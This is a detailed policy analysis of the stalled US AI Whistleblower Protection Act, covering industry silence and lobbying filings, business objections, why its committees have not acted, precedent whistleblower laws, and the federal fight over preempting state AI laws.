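In June 2025, LawAI researchers saw no substantial pushback from industry and thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had encountered (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). They warned that opponents might still speak up in the following weeks. Eighteen months later, the closest thing to a public business critique is a note to clients from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers.

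A company that has said nothing about the bill may privately dislike it, be willing to accept it, or never have studied it, so its silence is not evidence of opposition or consent.

### What the lobbying disclosures show

Organizations that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports listing the issues they worked on, with bill numbers where practicable, but they do not have to say which side they took. If OpenAI listed S. 1792, its report would show that its lobbyists had discussed the bill, but not whether they wanted it to pass. Some filers volunteer their position. One *Lobbying Report* (2025), which names staff of the advocacy group Demand Progress as its lobbyists, records "opposition" to federal preemption of state AI laws.

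Quiver Quantitative, which matches lobbying reports to bills, listed no companies lobbying on the Senate bill (S. 1792) in April 2026, but it warns that its data may be incomplete. Individual filings are more informative, though companies fill them in very differently.

Anthropic gives the most detail. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April through June lists 13 AI-related bills besides the defense bill and the federal budget. Two are Hawley's, one on chatbots for minors and one on job losses from AI. The whistleblower bill is not listed, even under labor issues, and it was not in the previous quarter's report either (Anthropic, 2026).

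Anthropic reported lobbying on the defense bill's AI provisions in the same quarter that Grassley and Coons proposed their whistleblower amendment to the bill. The lobbying entry also mentions export controls and national security, so it is unclear whether the company lobbied on the amendment. Another entry, for AI "legislation, regulations and standards", could cover almost any AI bill.

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, gives much less detail. It lists only broad subjects such as artificial intelligence, copyright and cybersecurity, with no bill numbers, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI lobbied on the bill. That quarter, OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the Labor Department, which would handle complaints under the bill. But the department also deals with AI's effects on jobs and training, so the contact may not have been about the bill.

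Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) summarizes the other large companies' lobbying filings for January through March. Meta and Google lobbied on children's online safety, copyright, chips and workforce training, and Microsoft lobbied on subjects including education, tax and software patents. The whistleblower bill's absence from the summary is weak evidence that the companies ignored it, because a news summary could easily leave out a minor bill.

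In its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for July through September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, lists 19 numbered House bills under labor, but not H.R. 3460. The bill is also missing from the science and technology list. Elsewhere, the report lists the Chip Security Act and the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower rules, so the Chamber does follow whistleblower policy when it matters to its members.

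The Chamber has not made the issue prominent since then. In October 2026 it wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees about the final defense bill. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) highlights provisions it supports on purchasing, cybersecurity and retail crime. The first objections in the letter concern stock buyback limits and the government's rights to contractors' technical data.

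An organization that does not name the bill in its lobbying reports may still have a position on it. In *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier concludes from a study of AI lobbying reports that "disclosure does not equal honesty". Encode publicly endorsed the bill when Grassley introduced it and signed the letter to Cassidy in the same quarter, but its lobbying report for that quarter does not name the bill (Encode AI, 2025). The report covers preemption, the defense bill and the Take It Down Act, a law on intimate images published without consent. Signing a letter does not necessarily involve a lobbyist, and companies can also influence a bill without leaving an entry, for example when an executive answers a question from a senator's staff or a trade association suggests changes to the wording.

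### Indirect evidence from state laws and company policies

Anthropic has come closest to endorsing the idea behind the federal bill. In September 2025 it publicly supported California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Anthropic's statement listed the whistleblower protections among SB 53's provisions, but the company was endorsing the bill as a whole, and SB 53 covers far fewer employers than the federal bill would.

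OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed New York's RAISE Act when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Their comments dealt mainly with transparency and the need for a national standard, so they are weak evidence of either company's view of whistleblower law. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, supported an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill included whistleblower protections, but people mostly debated its safety testing and liability provisions.

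Bullock and Arnold report that two libertarian-minded commentators reacted favorably to SB 53's whistleblower protections: Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst. Neither speaks for an AI developer.

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In its safety policy that same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of the policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Such policies should make it easier for companies to comply with the bill, but they are a poor substitute for it because a company can rewrite them, and a worker punished despite one may have no way to enforce it.

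The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, has the same weakness. On December 3, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. These steps don't address how companies treat employees who report problems. The standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027, could add a reporting channel, but a voluntary commitment would not by itself let a fired worker sue for reinstatement or back pay.

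### The business case against the bill

Companies have said little about this bill, so the case against it has to come from Fisher Phillips, supporters who anticipate objections, and arguments that businesses could make but are not known to have made about it.

**Trade secrets.** Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, acknowledge that an overly broad whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets and pass them to competitors. They think this bill avoids the problem by limiting who may receive a report.

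A company could argue that a report to Congress might leak and destroy the value of a method that took years to develop, although none is known to have done so publicly. The bill would protect whistleblowers who report to any member of Congress, but it sets no rules for how the recipient must store technical information. Congressional offices vary in how well they guard documents, and the Constitution shields members from lawsuits over what they say on the floor.

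Supporters can point out that the House text of the bill protects only a "lawful act". An engineer who sent model files to a rival would have no protection. An engineer who copied thousands of confidential pages to prove one danger to a Senate committee would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the copying was lawful. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring secure channels for technical evidence, without weakening protection for people who describe a danger in general terms.

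In *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), Fisher Phillips tells employers that the bill would apply to "just about any AI system". The firm expects complaints about supposedly biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards and "other subjective concerns". It suggests that industry groups comment on the bill's scope, especially if the bill could cover every employer that uses AI. The firm has a commercial reason to stress the risks because it offers to help clients lobby, but its reading of the scope is largely right.

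The supporters have a good answer on the meaning of danger. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal whistleblower law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" danger for decades. Bullock and Arnold add that fears of highly speculative future harm would probably not qualify. A worker who disliked an algorithm would therefore have a weak claim unless they reasonably believed it broke federal law or seriously endangered people.

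This answer is incomplete because most of the decisions interpreting the phrase concern federal agencies, and juries would have to apply it to private companies and a new technology. It also doesn't address the complaint about which employers the bill covers. Congress could limit the bill to AI developers, which would satisfy many businesses, but a nurse who reported that a hospital's AI was recommending dangerous doses would then not be protected.

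Fisher Phillips warns that employers would have to preserve internal messages about AI concerns, revise their policies and train managers. Businesses could raise three other objections, though no company or trade association is known to have done so. They could argue that the burden of proof favors workers, that double back pay would make settlements more expensive, and that an employee who expected to be fired for poor work might report a danger first to make the dismissal look like retaliation.

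Supporters reply that the bill only bars companies from retaliating, but companies would still have to pay for lawyers and record-keeping. The bill uses the airline law's procedure, which gives companies some protection. The Labor Department must drop a complaint that does not make a basic case, and it can order a worker who files a frivolous one to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. That sum would hardly deter a well-paid engineer, so a documented process showing that the company had a fair reason for its decision, which Fisher Phillips recommends, is a better safeguard.

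Fisher Phillips lists the bill's limits on arbitration and confidentiality agreements among the five things employers most need to know about it. Business groups, including the Chamber, have long defended arbitration in general as quicker and cheaper than going to court. An AI company could also argue that a private hearing protects its technology, but no one is known to have made this argument against the bill either.

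Sayidali and colleagues object to arbitration because companies use it to keep disputes out of public view. Congress agreed with that reasoning in 2010, when it barred forced arbitration of retaliation claims under the main whistleblower law for publicly traded companies. Judges can seal technical evidence, so a company does not need arbitration to keep a model's design secret.

Confidentiality agreements are likely to cause more disagreement later. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. They want the bill to penalize companies for imposing such agreements at all, as a Securities and Exchange Commission rule already does. One case under that rule ended in an $18 million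 penalty. The current bill would only stop a company from using the agreement against a worker's claim, so businesses have reason to prefer it to the penalties its supporters want to add next.

**Overlap with existing law.** A business could argue that the country already has enough whistleblower laws and that another would let workers bring several claims over one dismissal, though no one is known to have made this argument against the bill. Whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg answer it in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), noting that the federal law for publicly traded companies covers reports of securities violations or fraud. SB 53 covers only the largest developers and does not explicitly let whistleblowers recover compensation for economic harm or distress.

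The objection that the bill overlaps with existing laws is weak when workers report dangers that break no law. It is stronger when they report lawbreaking, because they might then have claims under two or three laws. Congress could address that by preventing workers from recovering the same lost pay twice.

The objection about which employers the bill covers seems the most likely to produce organized opposition, because companies outside the AI industry could share it. Fisher Phillips returned to the point a year later in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), which reviews a broader House AI proposal with similar protections. The firm told clients that those protections would extend to workers at any employer.

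### Why companies have stayed quiet

AI companies have plenty of lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying from April through June 2026, and Google spent $3.57 million.

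Companies may have thought that the bill would not advance, since no markup was scheduled, and that attacking it publicly would only draw attention to it. But lobbyists sometimes act before a bill moves. The Chamber's 2025 report includes draft bills and "potential legislation" that no one had yet introduced. The explanation also became weaker in June 2026, when the amendment to the defense bill gave the proposal a better chance of a vote.

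The companies had problems that month that would have seemed more urgent than a whistleblower amendment. Axios reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, which took its models offline and led to hurried negotiations. The government also delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model.

Companies may also have avoided opposing the bill publicly because it would embarrass them. OpenAI could hardly oppose it without drawing attention back to its exit agreements, and any company that objected would lead people to ask what its employees might report. But this doesn't explain why trade associations would avoid a public fight, since they often take unpopular positions so that their members don't have to. An association could have asked Congress to limit the bill to AI developers without sounding hostile to whistleblowers.

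Companies may also be saving their lobbying effort for preemption, which would affect them far more. In March 2025, OpenAI took the White House a list of priorities that included overriding state AI laws, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI and Microsoft lobbied before Trump signed the December 2025 order against those laws. Obernolte sponsors the House whistleblower bill and has also led the push for preemption, so a company that wanted his help on preemption would have little reason to attack his other bill.

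Election spending adds little to this explanation, because there is no public evidence that the money was meant to help or hurt the whistleblower bill or its sponsors. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future, a political committee funded largely by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed to have $125 million. Committees backed by Meta and Anthropic planned to spend $65 million and $20 million. Andreessen Horowitz, where Casado works, is another major funder of Leading the Future, so opposition to state AI laws is evidently compatible with some sympathy for whistleblowers.

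Preemption explains where companies spend their money better than it explains their silence, because a short letter on the whistleblower bill would take little effort. The simplest explanation may be that most companies can accept the bill but see no benefit in asking for it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that a developer can endorse whistleblower protections. No company has endorsed this bill, which suggests indifference or mild reluctance more than hidden enthusiasm.

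Later events could help show which of these explanations is right. If companies thought the bill was dead, they should start lobbying on it once a committee schedules a markup or negotiators consider it for the defense bill. If they feared embarrassment, the evidence would be private, such as a trade association's suggested edits or a staff member's account of a meeting. If they were holding back because of preemption, their behavior should change once Congress settles that question, or they should offer to accept whistleblower protections as part of a deal. Lobbying reports for October through December 2026 may show who worked on the bill in its last weeks, but they are due on January 20, 2027, after this Congress has ended.

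## Why has no committee voted on it, and how did similar bills pass?

There is no record that either committee that received the bill has held a hearing or markup on it. In July 2026, a site that tracks Congress showed no hearings, amendments or other committee work to date on the Senate version, S. 1792. AIP lists the introduction as the only action on the House version, H.R. 3460.

### Why the bill went to the labor committees

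Under Senate rules, a bill goes to the committee that handles its main subject. The presiding officer chooses the committee, in practice on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian. S. 1792 concerns AI, but it would change employment law. According to the official U.S. Congress text, its purpose is to "prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers". That made the natural choices the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee in the Senate and, in the House, the Education and Workforce Committee, which has jurisdiction over labor generally.

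Grassley's earlier whistleblower bills for private companies went to his own committee, Judiciary, because he and his allies wrote them as changes to criminal and antitrust law, which Judiciary handles. The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 began in a bill on criminal fraud and amended the federal criminal code. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 amended an antitrust law. But both laws created employment claims that start at the Labor Department and follow the airline procedure, as the AI bill would.

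The AI bill is not part of a larger bill, so its employment claim alone determined which committee received it. Grassley might have kept control by putting the protections into a bill on trade secret theft, which Judiciary also handles. Such a bill would have suited the provisions on stolen AI but not those on dangers to the public.

As Judiciary chairman, Grassley can hold a hearing on AI whistleblowers, but his committee cannot vote on a bill that the Senate has referred to another committee. He could instead ask the Senate for unanimous consent to take the bill away from the labor committee and pass it at once. Party leaders would normally check with Cassidy first, but Cassidy would only have to not object and would not have to spend any committee time on the bill. Grassley is not known to have made such a request.

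### Counting the committee votes

Cassidy's committee has 12 Republicans, 10 Democrats and one independent, Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who leads its minority. If everyone attends, 12 votes can send a bill to the full Senate. By June 2026, Hawley was the only committee member who had cosponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

The bill would probably survive a committee vote if Cassidy held one. Hawley, Sanders and the ten Democrats would provide exactly the 12 votes it would need. Neither Sanders nor any of the ten Democrats has publicly promised to vote for it, but they have little obvious reason to refuse. Democrats have supplied nearly all the bill's newer sponsors, and Markey, a committee member, put AI whistleblower protections in a bill of his own.

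In theory those 12 could hold the vote without Cassidy's help. Senate rules let three members of a committee ask for a special meeting, and if the chair does not call one, a majority can. Senators almost never do this. Hawley would have to side with every Democrat against the Republican chair, who also decides what happens to Hawley's other bills in the committee.

The House bill is in a worse position because none of its eight supporters sits on the Education and Workforce Committee. They can lobby the chairman, Tim Walberg of Michigan, but they can't raise the bill at a committee meeting or offer it as an amendment during the markup of another bill.

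### Why the chairmen have not acted

Neither Cassidy nor Walberg is known to have commented publicly on the bill, including after the 22 advocacy groups wrote to Cassidy in June 2025, so the reasons for the delay can only be inferred.

In a September 2023 white paper, written when he was the committee's senior Republican, Cassidy argued against one sweeping set of AI rules and preferred to adapt existing law to each field. That gives him no clear reason to oppose this bill, which sets no rules for building AI. But the paper suggests that he sees AI mainly as a matter for health, education and labor policy, and the bill is largely about security and dangerous models.

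**Other priorities** are certainly part of the explanation in the Senate. Cassidy's committee covers drug approval, vaccines, health research, schools, universities and pensions as well as labor, and it examines nominees for two large departments and several health agencies. Its chairman can easily go two years without taking up a seven-sponsor bill that nobody on the committee wrote.

It explains less in the House. On November 30, 2026, three of the 12 measures on the House's fast-track list came from the Education and Workforce Committee, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026). One of the three, which would revise federal boxing law, is sponsored by Brian Jack, a Georgia Republican who does not sit on the committee either. Walberg's committee will evidently advance modest bills from non-members when House leaders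 want them.

**Republicans may be reluctant to create employment claims.** The House committee's record fits this explanation fairly well. LegisLetter's list of labor bills in Congress includes five Democratic bills before that committee that would give workers new rights or employers new duties, on matters such as sick leave, heat and workplace violence. None had moved by June 2026, but Kiley's two worker-classification bills, which would limit who counts as an employee, had. One, on direct sellers and real estate agents, passed the House 237 to 180 on December 3, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Floor Activity Summary* (2026).

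Cassidy has similar interests. In July 2025 he and two Republican colleagues introduced a package that would, among other things, let companies offer benefits to independent workers without making them employees. A bill that would let contractors sue the companies that hire them doesn't fit easily with that goal.

But the five stalled Democratic bills are much larger and more expensive than the AI bill, so they are weak evidence of how Republicans would treat it. A Republican bill to end compulsory union fees nationwide, with 123 cosponsors, had also stalled in the same committee. And Republican senators have repeatedly let bills allowing whistleblower claims against private employers pass without objection, as they did with the antitrust law.

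**No sponsor controls the agenda.** This seems to be the most important reason. Grassley is one of the most senior Republicans in the Senate, but he has to ask another chairman, Cassidy, to take up this bill. In the House, Obernolte has to ask Walberg. Both chairmen would get little credit if the bill passed and no blame if they ignored it.

### How earlier whistleblower laws passed

| Measure | First introduced | Route | Became law |
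|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower section | March 2002 | Added to a corporate fraud bill | July 2002 |
| Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act | July 2012 | On its own | December 2020 |
| Money-laundering whistleblower overhaul | 2019 | Defense bill | January 2021 |
| Money-laundering whistleblower changes | Late 2021 | Annual spending bill | December 2022 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | No committee action | Not enacted |

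Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in under five months, mainly because of two corporate disasters. Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Investigators then found that soon after an employee, Sherron Watkins, raised concerns about Enron's accounts, a lawyer had advised the company that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

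Leahy, then chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced a fraud bill in March 2002 that would protect such employees. Grassley worked on the whistleblower section with him, and the committee approved the bill unanimously in April. In June the telephone company WorldCom admitted to almost $4 billion in false accounting. On July 10 the Senate voted 97 to 0 to add Leahy's bill to a larger one on accounting and corporate fraud. The final version passed 99 to 0 in the Senate and 423 to 3 in the House, and President George W. Bush signed it on July 30.

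The law gave employees of every publicly traded company a claim against their employer, so Congress has been willing to impose whistleblower rules on powerful businesses. But it did so when millions of people had just lost savings and few members wanted to defend corporate managers. OpenAI's exit agreements are a good counterpart to the Enron lawyer's advice, but the AI bill has not followed an event comparable to Enron's bankruptcy.

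The 2020 criminal antitrust whistleblower law is the closest match to the AI bill. Grassley was again a main sponsor, the law applies to private employers in general, and workers complain first to the Labor Department. It protects people who tell the government or a supervisor about crimes such as price-fixing and bid-rigging.

Grassley and Leahy introduced the first version in July 2012, a year after the Government Accountability Office reported wide support for such protection among the antitrust experts it interviewed. The Senate passed versions by unanimous consent in 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2019. The first three of these died in the House. House leaders brought up the fourth under suspension of the rules on December 8, 2020, and it passed by voice vote. President Trump signed it on December 23.

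So four times over six years, under both Democratic and Republican control, no senator blocked a new retaliation claim against private companies. This is good evidence that Republican senators don't object to such claims on principle. But the House could still delay the bill, because an earlier one with no known opponents waited there for seven years after first passing the Senate.

The House passed the earlier bill in a lame-duck session and the president signed it two weeks later, which may encourage supporters of the AI bill. However, the Senate had passed the same text fourteen months before the House vote. As of December 2026, neither chamber has passed the AI bill, and no committee has examined it.

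Congress changed the whistleblower rules for money laundering in 2020 and 2022 as part of much larger bills. Federal law already offered rewards to people who reported money laundering, but generally capped them at $150,000, and few people came forward. In 2019, members of both chambers introduced broad overhauls of money-laundering law. The leaders of the Senate Banking Committee backed a package for the defense bill the next year, and the final text raised the maximum award to 30 percent of the penalties collected and added protection against retaliation. Trump vetoed the defense bill over unrelated disputes. Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, and the bill became law on January 1, 2021.

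The new program had no guaranteed minimum award and no money set aside to pay awards. Grassley and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat who sat on the Banking Committee, introduced a bill in late 2021 to fix both problems. Congress put the changes into the annual spending bill, which passed the Senate 68 to 29 and the House 225 to 201, and President Joe Biden signed it on December 29, 2022. The changes set a 10 percent minimum award, created a fund and extended the program to sanctions violations.

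The money laundering whistleblower laws show how useful it can be to attach a proposal to a larger bill, and how much it helps to have the right committee's leaders on board before negotiations begin. They also show a possible compromise, which is to start with a narrower law that is easier to pass. The 2020 law's ban on retaliation did not apply to federally insured banks and credit unions, which older whistleblower laws already covered, and Congress revisited the law within two years. The reward program took longer to set up properly. Almost four years after the second law, the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for regulations to carry it out.

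### What happened to similar bills in this Congress

**Government contractors.** The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, the bill on reprisals ordered by federal employees, has advanced much further than the AI bill. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved the current version, S. 874, with changes. Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced S. 874 in 2025 and an earlier version in 2023.

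congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows that Peters called that bill up by unanimous consent on April 29, 2026. A newer bill, S. 4631, went to the House instead. On May 21, Majority Leader John Thune asked the Senate to pass it, and congress.wiki records no objection.

In the House, Robert Garcia of California, the senior Democrat on the Oversight Committee, introduced a matching bill in September 2025. The committee approved it 44 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*. The House passed it by voice vote on July 20, 2026, according to *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (House Oversight Democrats, 2026), a joint announcement by Garcia and Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee.

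It was still not law, because the two chambers had passed different versions. The House version left out contractors for the intelligence agencies, and FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* notes that the chambers still had to settle their differences. The House tried to settle them on November 30 by taking up the Senate's bill with amendments.

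That debate was friendly. Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, argued that missing protections had discouraged contractors from coming forward, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, agreed, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). After the chair announced that the ayes had won the voice vote, Grothman objected that too few members were present, which postponed the vote. House members routinely make this objection to get a recorded vote later, and Grothman had moved the bill himself, so it was not a sign of opposition.

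Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) reports that the House set the recorded vote for December 1. The result is unconfirmed. If the House passed the amended bill, the Senate would still have to accept the changes before the bill could go to the president. The bill had a 44 to 0 committee vote and passed both chambers in some form, but it was still unfinished in the last weeks of the Congress.

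This bill has an easier path because it targets wrongdoing by the federal government. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who distrusts both regulation and federal agencies, chairs the committee that approved the Senate version and also sits on Cassidy's committee. A member like Paul could easily support protection against reprisals by officials and still reject a new legal claim against AI companies.

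S. 1473, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would protect and reward people who report illegal exports, especially the smuggling of advanced AI chips to American adversaries. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in April 2025, a month before the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Both sit on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls.

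On May 20, 2026, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, proposed an amendment on Rounds's behalf to replace the bill's entire text, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Senators usually do this when they have already agreed to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The amendment alone does not show that the Senate passed the bill, and the House is not known to have voted on it.

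The new text would be tougher on companies than the AI bill in some ways. Whistleblowers could collect 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information led to. They could report anonymously, and the Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. A worker who suffered retaliation could go directly to federal court without complaining to the Labor Department first. The text would bar awards for some compliance staff and auditors unless an exception applied, such as having waited 120 days after reporting inside the company.

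This is the best evidence that Republicans may be willing to expose the technology industry to whistleblower claims. The bill would affect chip companies and their distributors, and a member of the Republican leadership brought its text to the floor. But its subject was China, it would reward reports of clear violations of existing law, and its sponsors belonged to the committee in charge. Supporters of the AI bill can also cite China, because of its clause on stolen AI. But the AI bill's most distinctive protection lacks the other two advantages, since it covers dangers that break no law and its sponsors are not on the committee in charge.

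**Consumer protection.** The FTC Whistleblower Act would protect and reward current and former employees who report violations of consumer or antitrust law to the Federal Trade Commission. Jan Schakowsky (D-Illinois), Lori Trahan and Tom Kean Jr. (R-New Jersey) introduced it on October 9, 2026, to coincide with the release of a film about Frances Haugen. Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) quotes Trahan as saying that workers who now go to the commission "take the risk alone".

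Schakowsky and Trahan introduced an earlier version in 2021, which expired when that Congress ended. The new bill will almost certainly expire too, since its sponsors introduced it less than three months before the end of the session and Schakowsky is retiring. All three sponsors sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees the commission, so whoever reintroduces the bill should have an easier start than Obernolte had.

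The FTC bill partly overlaps with the AI bill. Under the FTC bill, an engineer who knew that a developer was lying to customers about its safety testing could report a deceptive practice to the commission, but would still need the AI bill to report a serious danger that the company had never lied about.

### Where the AI bill differs

Three of the laws in the table passed as parts of larger bills, and the fourth, the antitrust law, passed without a recorded vote in either chamber. The AI bill could take either path without winning many more cosponsors, because both depend on a few leaders agreeing and nobody objecting strongly. It lacks a committee leader who wants to start that process.

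The proposals that advanced usually had the support of a senior member of the committee handling them. Leahy chaired the committee that approved the Sarbanes-Oxley protections, Banking leaders backed the money-laundering package, and Peters and Garcia were the senior Democrats on the committees handling the contractor bill. The antitrust law is a partial exception, because its sponsors had influence on the Senate Judiciary Committee but none in the House, where the bill stalled.

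The AI bill would also protect a wider range of reports than most of these measures. The Sarbanes-Oxley, antitrust, money-laundering and export-control provisions cover reports of violations of law, while the AI bill would also cover reports of dangers that break no law. Existing contractor law offers some precedent, since it protects contractors' employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Congress accepted that standard for companies that take federal money, but the AI bill would extend it to nearly every employer that uses AI.

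The industry's power is the hardest factor to judge. Public companies, banks and chip exporters are powerful too, and Congress has passed or seriously considered whistleblower bills covering all of them. AI companies have not openly fought this bill, either. LegisLetter's page on the bill, S. 1792, lists eight lobbying filings by BSA The Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, but does not show which side BSA took.

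The industry's influence would matter more if Cassidy agreed to release the bill or Walberg scheduled a markup, because the industry could then stop unanimous consent by objecting privately to one senator. Grassley kept reintroducing the antitrust bill until the House acted, and he could do the same with the AI bill. But the antitrust bill passed the Senate within sixteen months of its first introduction, while the AI bill has gone almost nineteen months without a hearing.

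## How has the fight over state AI laws affected it?

The fight over state AI laws has had little visible effect on the bill's progress, because the bill is stuck in committees that do not handle preemption of state laws. The fight has mattered more for the larger AI bills that might carry the whistleblower protections into law. On May 14, 2025, the day before Grassley introduced the bill, a House committee approved a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. That attempt at preemption failed, and so have the later ones in Congress.

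### From the House moratorium to the White House recommendations

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium in the Republican budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, except laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

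A budget bill was attractive because it does not need 60 votes in the Senate. But Senate rules limit such a bill to measures that affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

Supporters of preemption often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, replied that the moratorium on state AI laws had little in common with that act, which dealt with one well-defined activity, state taxes on internet access.

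Blackburn objected to the moratorium, partly because Tennessee had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to compromise on a five-year moratorium that would have exempted state laws on child safety and people's likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics warned that this condition would cancel the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote.

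The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz also voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. The vote is better evidence that the Senate would not suspend state laws without federal rules to replace them than that senators oppose preemption in general. The whistleblower groups that wrote to congressional leaders in December 2025 made the broader claim, citing the vote as a bipartisan consensus that preemption is "the wrong approach".

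Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language, and Trump publicly urged Congress to act. The leaders hoped to add the language to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. The White House renewed its request the following March, and SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) mentioned the failed attempt.

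Trump then acted without Congress, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and make the states that have them ineligible for some broadband money.

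An executive order can start lawsuits and attach conditions to some grants, but it cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who leads the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made that argument at each step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may still lead states to weaken their laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending.

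The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House released on March 20, 2026, as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It recommends that Congress override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and bar states from regulating AI development at all. States could still enforce general laws against AI companies, including laws on fraud and consumer protection, and set rules for their own use of AI. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) point out in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that these recommendations are nonbinding. By late November 2026, Congress had not enacted any of them.

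### Has the White House taken a position on AI whistleblowers?

The White House appears to have taken no position on the bill. Neither the executive order nor the March recommendations mention whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had raised the subject in March 2025, when it asked the White House to work with Congress on a program for reporting "dangerous signs of AI control loss or negligent practices".

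The closest the White House has come to taking a position on the act is a letter about a state bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who once worked at Google, introduced HB 286, which would have required companies building the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans and protected employees who reported safety concerns. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The bill failed after the letter arrived. PYMNTS reports that it had advanced out of committee unanimously and capped penalties at $1 million.

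Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill* drew attention to the Utah bill's whistleblower protections, but there is no sign that the White House opposed the bill because of them. The White House's letter gave no legal reasons, and a source told Axios that officials had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. A White House official later told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not directly address the letter (NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026)).

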